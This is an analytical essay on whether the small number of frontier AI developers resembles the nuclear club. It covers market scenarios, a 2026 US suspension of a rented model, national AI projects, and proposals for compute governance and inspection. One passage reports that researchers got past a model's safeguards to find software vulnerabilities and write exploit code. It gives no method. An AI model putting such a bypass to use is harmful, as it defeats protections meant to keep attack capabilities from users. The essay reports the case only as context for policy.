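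Cotra thinks the simple remedy, keeping several companies at the same level, would be hard to arrange and also risky, because a closer race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. In a comment on the essay, a reader, Linch, argues that governments are more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies before any company becomes that powerful. The frontier developers would then be much more like the nuclear club, whose members were all governments.

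### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz, a policy adviser who wants to limit the power of large technology companies, does not predict whether size or commoditisation will win, and he advises governments to prepare for several outcomes.

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Result |
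|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | More companies catch up, and profits move to applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very large companies make nearly identical models |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general use | Low | Companies with unusual data lead in separate fields |
| Big AI | No | High | A few companies stay ahead and earn large profits |

In late 2026 the frontier looks most like Big AI, because costs are high and rising and customers pay much more for the best models. Gahntz argues that only this scenario would justify the frontier developers' very high valuations, so their investors are in effect betting on it. A few months behind the frontier, the market looks more like Generic AI, because many companies can run the same open-weight model and compete on price. But developers still need billions of dollars to train the next open-weight models.

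Brent Crude AI, named after a grade of oil, may be the least stable of the four. If several companies spent tens of billions of dollars on nearly identical models, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the models, and nobody would earn enough to pay for training. Some companies would have to leave the market until the rest could raise prices, unless governments or profitable parent companies covered the losses. Google and Alibaba could absorb losses for much longer than Moonshot or MiniMax.

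In all four scenarios, Gahntz expects the companies that supply chips and compute to do well. Even in Generic AI, where the number of developers would grow most, newcomers would run their models mostly on the hyperscalers' hardware.

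## States without a frontier developer

Frontier AI developers are all companies, unlike the members of the nuclear club, which were all governments. Nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so about 190 other states have to get frontier models from abroad. Many of these states can use the best models, whereas no state outside the nuclear club could use a nuclear weapon. The value of this access depends on how much being able to use a model differs from owning it and from being able to cut others off from it.

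### Owning, using and cutting off

In 1964 the United States owned nuclear weapons, could use them, and could keep them from its allies. West Germany could do none of this alone. Its aircraft could carry American nuclear bombs, but American troops guarded the bombs and only the American president could release them. West Germany still benefited from deterrence, because Soviet leaders had to assume that an attack might bring an American nuclear response. This protected it every day without anyone using a weapon, but West Germans could not find out whether the United States would keep its promise unless they were attacked.

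When a country rents a model over the internet, its companies and ministries use it daily, but the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer or the developer's government can therefore end the country's access within hours. Customers notice a cut-off at once, but it usually does them limited harm because they can switch to a slightly weaker model. West Germany had no other protector about as strong as the United States.

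Some states depend only partly on a foreign supplier. Britain owned its warheads but planned to carry them on Skybolt, an American missile. In December 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt because of its cost and poor test results, then agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead. Similarly, a country that runs an open-weight model can keep its copy but relies on a foreign developer to publish the next one.

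| Case | Owns the capability? | Can use it without permission? | Who can cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany in the 1960s | No | No | The United States |
| Britain after 1962 | Warheads yes, but bought its missiles | Yes | The United States, from new missiles and parts |
| Country renting a closed model | No | No | The developer or its government |
| Country running an open-weight model | One copy | Yes, within the licence | Nobody for that copy; the developer for later models |

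### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to a rented model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

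At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not foreigners lawfully resident in the country. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

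Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, said that in its own tests weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

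The order's legal basis was weak. Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls the use of these grounds against every foreign person unprecedented.

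It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the department might point to the risk of distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers. But the regulations exempt the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from it.

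Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had written to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had and whether he had consulted other agencies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the export control official, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

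The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic first restored that model to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with computing capacity to test them.

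### One American member or three

The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design American warheads, but the United States counted as one nuclear power because one president controlled the weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by contrast, each decide for themselves what to train and, most of the time, whom to serve.

To a foreign government that wants access to American models, though, the United States now looks like a single member. Lutnick stopped one company with a letter, and a request was enough to hold back another. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme for companies to work with the government before releasing frontier models. The French AI and Digital Council (2026) sees the American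 approach as close to the Chinese one, in which the state asserts control.

But the power to stop a company from selling a model is narrower than control of the model. No American weapons laboratory could have refused to let the president use its bombs, whereas earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of American citizens and for fully autonomous weapons. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company went to court.

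The United States is therefore best counted as one member when the question is who can deny foreigners a model, and as three or more when the question is who develops the models and how fast. China also counts as one member for access to models that run on its companies' computers, but its government can cut off less access because so many Chinese developers publish their weights.

### How allies reacted

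The order applied to close allies and rivals alike. Before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards. The British government asked for an exemption, and DW reports that Washington refused. Congress had similarly ended the atomic partnership with Britain in 1946.

G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June. French president Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Grenada Chronicle's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). He warned that nobody would buy American models that the US government could switch off overnight. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* describes talks on a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models.

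Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Los Angeles Times, *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). France acted fastest. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would get a tool based on Mistral's models (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*).

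### Dependence as a reason to build

Distrust of a more powerful ally helped persuade Britain, France and China to build nuclear weapons. The Fable 5 suspension produced the same kind of distrust, but much weaker action. Attlee's ministers decided to build a British bomb five months after Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain. In June 2026, allied governments requested access and announced plans to buy from local companies, but none announced a decision to train a frontier model. France chose Mistral even though its models were far from the frontier, so it evidently preferred a dependable model to the best one for office work.

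The suspension was also short and did limited damage. While it was in force, White House adviser David Sacks said the administration hoped to lift it as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). Customers could use Opus 4.8 or an OpenAI model in the meantime, whereas France in 1956 had no substitute for American protection.

Governments also worry about a different risk. Britain and France doubted that the United States would sacrifice its own cities to defend them. With AI, they fear that it will withhold technology it could sell at a profit. The profit motive makes a long cut-off less likely, but it didn't prevent a short one.

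In *The Moonshot*, a commentary on the suspension, Leicht (2026) describes the order as a response to a domestic security problem and the harm to allies as accidental. If he is right, it is reassuring that Washington had not turned against its allies, but they could not have avoided the cut-off by being more loyal. Similarly, the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt for American reasons, and Britain suffered the consequences.

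The suspension is therefore a weak test of whether dependence will lead states to build their own frontier AI systems. A cut-off that lasted a year, or one that the United States used to extract concessions on trade or defence, would give allies a motive much closer to the one that led France to build nuclear weapons.

### Where the computers are

A state that wanted its own frontier developer would first need computers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of global AI computing capacity at about three-quarters, as Segal does, and the European Union's at 5 per cent. Its figures for October 2025 are 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined.

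The shares are more useful than the totals, which probably cover only the large clusters that researchers have identified. The three figures add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what chip makers had sold by the end of that year, and OpenAI alone was using more than the total given for the United States. The true American share could still be lower if governments and companies elsewhere own many small clusters.

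A state may also host AI chips without controlling them. In 2025 Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute mapped where cloud companies offer AI chips and found such hubs in only 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so American and Chinese companies together ran about 95 per cent of them.

For a state that worries about being cut off, who operates a data centre matters more than where it is. Lutnick's order bound Anthropic wherever its customers or the computers were, so a data centre in Frankfurt or Dublin gave European users no protection. The host government can still tax and regulate the building, and could seize it in an emergency, but it would then have the chips without the model or the staff who ran the chips.

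The United Arab Emirates has accepted dependence on the United States in exchange for AI computing capacity. The local company G42 is building a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. The country would host more AI computing than most of Europe, but its access would depend on those two American companies and on American export licences.

### National projects

State-backed AI projects have multiplied since 2023, though most are small by frontier standards. India approved a programme of about $1.25 billion in 2024, roughly a thirtieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. In August 2025 South Korea picked five domestic teams to develop national models with government support, and planned to drop the weakest along the way. Switzerland trained the Apertus model on a public supercomputer.

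After the Fable 5 order, Britain's AI minister pointed to a government investment of £1.1 billion in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Europe's public supercomputers include Jupiter in Germany, which has 24,000 GPUs. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected them by 2027.

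Other governments rely on private national champions. Cohere, a Canadian developer, bought the struggling German company Aleph Alpha. Bergen and Nussbaum say the companies presented the deal as a diplomatic alliance. Mistral was negotiating with investors at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. Such companies can give a country models that Washington cannot switch off, but none has the revenue or the chips to reach the frontier alone.

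### A joint project by middle powers

Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose that middle-sized democracies, which they call "bridge powers", pool their resources instead. Their economic argument is sound, because each country can pay for its own use of a model while the group shares the fixed cost of training, which no member could afford alone.

Their projections for the leading developer's costs, in billions of dollars, are:

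| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Largest computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These sums seem affordable for a group of rich countries, but they are only part of the cost. According to the blueprint, staying competitive requires continuous research as well as building individual models. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, which includes serving customers, is almost nine times the projected cost of that year's largest cluster. The European Union's commitments of more than €20 billion (about $23 billion) would cover less than half of that one year's spending.

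**Compute.** The blueprint's case for compute rests largely on the gigafactories, which would have 500,000 chips between them. If each chip were worth two and a half H100s, as Nvidia's newer ones roughly are, they would equal 1.25 million H100s, about as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's fleet would reach the equivalent of about 7 million by the end of 2026 if it grew fourfold that year, as Epoch AI expected. The gigafactories would then have between a fifth and a sixth of OpenAI's compute. If compute and efficiency both tripled every year, a developer with that share whose budget kept pace would be about nine months behind the leader, which is much closer than Mistral has come.

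Even that estimate favours the partnership, because it compares a European fleet in 2027 with an American one in 2026 and assumes that the European Union reserves all five sites for one project. However, a partnership with few customers could use nearly all its chips for research, while OpenAI needs about half of its chips to serve users.

The partnership would also have to buy most of its chips from American companies, so the US government could block it before it trained anything. Carney's proposed coalition would partly address this. He wants Britain, Canada and European countries to join Japan and South Korea in sharing computers, and to use their companies' place in the chip supply chain as leverage. If the US withheld chips, the group could withhold advanced lithography machines, on which the Netherlands has a monopoly, and South Korea's share of memory chips.

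**Talent.** Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that a partnership could "call home" many of them with good pay and an inspiring purpose. But the figure includes researchers who left their home country decades ago and may not want to return. Citations also measure influence in published research, not the practical skill that Meta has struggled to buy. A government project would probably have to match Meta's pay to attract people who can already work at the frontier. American policy might help it recruit, since the Fable 5 order briefly barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using their own company's models.

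The case for a partnership is most convincing on data, because most training text is public and partners can share the cost of cleaning it. They can also split the larger expense of hiring experts to write and mark examples. Hospitals, companies and public bodies might contribute records that American developers cannot get, although European privacy law would limit this. At first, the partnership would lack important data on what hundreds of millions of users ask a model to do and where it fails them.

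Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, have been cited as precedents for an AI partnership, but uranium enrichment is a closer one. In 1958 France, West Germany and Italy agreed to pay jointly for an enrichment plant, but de Gaulle ended the arrangement within months because he wanted a purely French bomb. The centrifuge partnership that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands formed in 1970 lasted and became a major commercial supplier. It had years to perfect its machines because enriched uranium from an older plant was as good as uranium from a new one, whereas an AI partnership that took as long would produce an obsolete model.

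Leicht thinks the coalition would be hard to hold together because the United States could offer one member data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. In June, Britain asked the United States for its own exemption before approaching its neighbours, which supports his view.

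### Whether following is enough

A cheaper course is to wait a few months and use open-weight models. Abecassis and colleagues accept that this may be adequate for many commercial uses, but they give four reasons against relying on it:

- Licences can restrict use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, rules out most military applications.
- Governments will press developers to stop publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough.
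- High fixed costs and low running costs favour a few winners, so the gap will widen.
- Followers lose income and productivity while they wait, and still have to spend money to keep up.

The licensing argument is the weakest. Some open-weight licences restrict very little, and a foreign company would struggle to stop a government from using a file it already had. The economic arguments are plausible, but open-weight models had fallen only slightly further behind by the first half of 2026. Members of a partnership that trailed by nine months would also still face the disadvantages of waiting.

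The risk that releases will stop is more serious, because it depends on decisions that the followers cannot influence. Releases had not stopped by autumn 2026, when Chinese developers were still publishing models with dangerous cyber capabilities. But most of the best open-weight models come from China, so a state that relies on them depends on Beijing instead of Washington. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publish less, since rival hosts take much of the income from their models.

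For a state that mainly wants to use AI, downloaded models provide most of what a domestic frontier developer would, and they keep working if the United States cuts off access. This weakens the motive to develop frontier models in a way that had no parallel with nuclear weapons. A partnership makes more sense as insurance against the end of open releases, but governments would have to start paying for it several years in advance, while new free models were still being released every few weeks.

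## Whether a small number makes control possible

Most proposals for controlling frontier AI count the small number of developers as an advantage. The step from few members to feasible control needs four premises:

1. Governments can identify the members.
2. They can monitor what the members do.
3. The members, or the governments above them, can agree on limits.
4. Outsiders cannot undo the agreement.

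A small number clearly helps with the first two premises, since watching ten companies is easier than watching a thousand. It also helps with agreement, but willingness matters more. If each party to an agreement has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 77 per cent with five parties, 60 per cent with ten and 8 per cent with fifty. For two reluctant parties, each with a 50 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance is 25 per cent, which is lower than for ten willing ones. The fourth premise depends on how quickly outsiders can catch up, whatever the number of members.

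### Belfield's proposal

Belfield proposes three layers of control. In the first, each government would regulate the developers in its own territory. A company planning a training run above a threshold (10²⁶ FLOP in his 2024 paper) would notify the government in advance. Later, the company would also need a risk assessment and perhaps approval. Auditors would check large data centres, and regulators could block the release of a model that failed independent tests.

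The second layer is an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would align national rules and check that countries followed them. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states the agency had found compliant. Developers in a state that lost its supply would soon fall behind, but the state could buy again once it complied.

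The agreement would need the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a register of who owns which chips. The controls would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips. This argument depends more on the number of suppliers than on the number of developers, so it would still hold with fifty developers if they all bought from the same few firms.

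Belfield lists developments that would make his proposals "much less motivating": more compute might stop producing better models, electricity might be too hard to concentrate in one place, algorithms might improve greatly, or developers might learn to spread a training run over many small sites. By late 2026 the leading developers were still buying far more compute every year and building gigawatt data centres, so the first two had not happened. Whether algorithms have improved enough is harder to judge, because they improve all the time. Belfield's controls would still apply to the leaders, who need as many chips as ever, but would miss a developer that reproduced an older capability on a small cluster.

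He also concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, divide states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it, and perhaps antagonise China. He replies that American export controls already have these effects, and that his scheme would at least offer China a way to regain access. He expected the controls to last because both American parties supported them. Washington has since allowed H200 sales to China, which weakens its threat to withhold chips from states that reject inspection.

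Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin as a group of American allies, without China. In that form it could control China only by denying it chips, and could not provide mutual limits. The allies' support is also less certain now that the United States has cut them off from a model without warning.

### What inspectors could see

Large data centres are easy to find, but inspectors also need to know what the chips inside are doing. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared training run cannot respond in time, so the auditor learns that it is in use but not what it is computing. Auditors can use the same method to check a chip's location. Belfield says that a chip moved from Europe to China would respond a few microseconds late, but light takes more than 20 milliseconds to cover that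 distance, so the delay should be easier to detect than he suggests.

Sastry and colleagues caution that methods for governing compute vary widely in readiness, with some in pilot use in 2024 and others still needing fundamental research. They also point out that some specialised models could be dangerous even though they take little compute to train, so monitoring large clusters would not detect them.

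Belfield assumed that each company would do only one or two frontier training runs a year, which would leave regulators few to check. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. If the later versions came from further training of the same underlying model, a rule triggered by large pre-training runs could have missed them.

Inspection is also a political problem. The Soviet Union's objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers have similar secrets. Satellites could verify a limit on the size of data centres without anyone's permission, but they could not verify a limit on what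 developers train inside them.

### The critics' case and the replies

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only when its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but Horowitz and Kahn expect smuggling, Chinese production and better algorithms to weaken any control over them.

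The early nuclear club did not meet this standard either, since every member made its own fissile material and the attempt to monopolise uranium at most slowed the Soviet programme. A fairer test for AI is how much delay chip controls would cause.

How long controls can delay an outsider depends on how quickly efficiency improves. Suppose that controls limit an outsider to a hundredth of the compute that a capability first required. If efficiency triples each year, the outsider needs ln 100 / ln 3 years, or about 4.2, to reproduce that capability. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as it might for a developer that copies proven methods, the delay is two years. Horowitz and Kahn accept that controls cause a delay, but say that governments then have to decide how to use it. They could, for example, repair vulnerable software before a model that takes little compute to train can attack it.

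Klyman and Piliero put more weight on copying, and add that users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards by training it a little more. Belfield answers that governments can act during training, before there is anything to copy. Klyman and Piliero agree that limits on chips can restrict who builds the most advanced models. But Belfield's controls would also have to cover publication and theft, or a single approved developer could release a model that everyone else was forbidden to train.

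Both critiques argue that commercial incentives favour wider access, because companies profit when more people use their models. Klyman and Piliero also cite Nvidia's repeated workarounds of export controls. This objection is strong for chip makers and for developers that publish weights to attract users. It is weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to their best models but keep the weights secret. They have a commercial reason to prevent copying, which a regulator can use to help limit the spread of those models.

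Horowitz and Kahn's last main objection is that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This gradual rise makes it harder to say when someone has broken the rules. It also makes a missed violation less serious, because one undetected model slightly over a limit might change little, while one undetected bomb could defeat the purpose of a nuclear agreement. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage. If it did, governments would have as much reason to cheat as they had with the bomb.

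Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear inspectors can separate peaceful from military activity, while the same AI model can help design a medicine or a nerve agent. They overstate how easy it is to separate the two in the nuclear case. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and several countries have extracted plutonium for civilian use. Still, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and nobody has a comparable way to measure a model's purpose. Belfield avoids this problem by regulating the size of training runs instead of their purpose, but this means inspecting many harmless projects.

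Much of this dispute depends on where the worst dangers arise. Horowitz and Kahn point out that if open models a few months behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, there is no small group of companies left to control. If the gravest dangers appear first in the largest models and take years to reach cheaper ones, Belfield's approach could prevent much harm. GLM-5.3 can turn published security fixes into attacks, half a year behind the best closed models. This supports the critics on cybersecurity, but it does not settle the matter for dangers that have not yet appeared.

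The critics would rather regulate behaviour than access. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero suggest copying the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and to warn each other of any. An AI version could require governments to report dangerous incidents or the start of a large training run. Such rules do not depend on there being few developers, though fewer would be easier to monitor.

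### Control when the nuclear club was small

A small number of members was not enough to bring nuclear weapons under control in 1946, when only the United States had them. That June it presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. But the plan needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which was still trying to build its first bomb.

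Under the American plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and no government could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first. In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect.

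Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz summarises, regard 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when influential people seriously discussed giving up the bomb. They say the plan failed because of growing hostility between the powers, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The nuclear club was already as small as it could be, and a smaller one would not have removed any of these causes.

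In 1963, three of the four nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had argued for years over underground tests, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. Washington wanted several inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Moscow would accept only two or three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, and each side could detect most of the banned tests from a distance. The Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn had also given the American and Soviet leaders a reason to show they could cooperate.

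France refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974. China denounced the treaty, held its first test a year later and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. Their tests added to radioactive fallout, and China's ended Kennedy's hope that a test ban would help keep it out of the nuclear club. The treaty still worked between the three signatories, which moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more.

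The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, when the nuclear club had five members. It needed the consent of far more than five governments, because its purpose was to stop countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden from building bombs. They gave up that option in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate on disarmament.

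Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both saw an advantage in limiting the spread of weapons. In 1946 an agreement would have frozen an American lead, but by 1968 neither superpower could gain much from further spread. Agreement came when the club was larger, the opposite of what we would expect if small numbers made control easier. But governments had also had two decades to learn about nuclear risks and to develop satellites and other means of verification, so the club's growth probably did not make the treaty possible.

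France and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. France declared in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed, so its absence did little harm. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s, which shows that a single nuclear state outside the treaty could help another country build a bomb. India never signed, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

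In all three cases, the prospects of agreement depended on which governments had to consent and what they wanted. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

### The agreements and appeals of 2026

The autumn of 2026 offers a second test, with few participants and several attempts at restraint.

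| Initiative | Who took part | Main absentees | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to slow down, September and November | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with SpaceXAI in September and Microsoft in November | Chinese developers and the US government | None in common |
| US–China dialogue, agreed in September | The two governments | Developers and all other governments | To talk and to warn each other of serious incidents |
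| White House accord, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers | Voluntary controls and audits |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | Other military powers | Human involvement in military decisions, with no published text |

Trump and Xi agreed in September to start regular talks on AI, which the American government now calls "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would begin by November. China called them an "important pathway", according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were setting up a direct channel for warnings about AI incidents and expected to compare methods of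 testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The channel resembles the arrangement at sea that Klyman and Piliero recommend. It does not require either country to train less, so neither has much reason to refuse it.

After the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. The account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was vaguer. It reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Only two countries had to agree, but an unwritten understanding with no way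 to check compliance is a weak form of control.

Nearly all frontier developers are under one of these two governments, so the dialogue left out few important parties. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea were not included. Their absence matters little while the talks cover only warnings and testing, but it would matter if the talks turned to limits on chips.

**The White House accord.** The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its signatories promise four layers of control:

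- systems that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks those systems;
- an outside auditor;
- a committee of independent directors that reviews the results and has problems corrected.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on a timetable. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to hire an auditor and form its internal team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by the end of January 2027. Each company's board committee would aim to hold its first compliance review by then too.

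The signatories include the five developers with the largest known computing fleets at the end of 2025, plus the leading chip designer. The accord therefore covers nearly all American developers. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, did not sign, and the accord also leaves out the Chinese companies that publish models with dangerous cyber skills. But the accord was easy to sign because it required so little, and broader membership would not have added much while the companies answered mainly to their own boards.

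On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Within nine hours the four biggest American developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). That speed is an advantage of having so few developers, since fifty companies could hardly have done the same.

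It also created a legal problem. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, because paying customers would get less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down alone.

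A court may well reject the claim, since public statements of support are not necessarily an agreement. But the suit raises an obstacle that the nuclear club never faced. A few companies that agree to limit their products may be running a cartel, unlike governments that agree by treaty to limit their arsenals. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to mediate such discussions or at least enable them.

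The government showed little interest. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, opened an investigation into several AI companies and warned them against using safety concerns to win rules that would shut out competitors. Congress had passed no new law on the subject by the end of November.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios report, recounts how the companies tried again on 30 November. Amodei asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. These proposals all seek more control over AI but would limit different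 things, and OpenAI's would require a measure of intelligence, on which there is no agreement yet.

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Large companies do have an interest in such rules, but Belfield's compute threshold would address part of the complaint, because a small company that adapts an existing model would fall below it.

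Anthropic also acted alone when it postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved engineers to safety and security work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller research runs would continue and make up for some of the delay. At Epoch AI's recent rate of progress, six weeks amount to about 1.6 points on its index, less than the gaps that often separate the leaders.

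Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long, which Anthropic will accept if its rivals have to accept it too. This is the usual problem of collective restraint, and it persists even with three or four leading companies. Stafford and colleagues, whose model Hatz reviews, find that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and the leading American developers are very closely matched.

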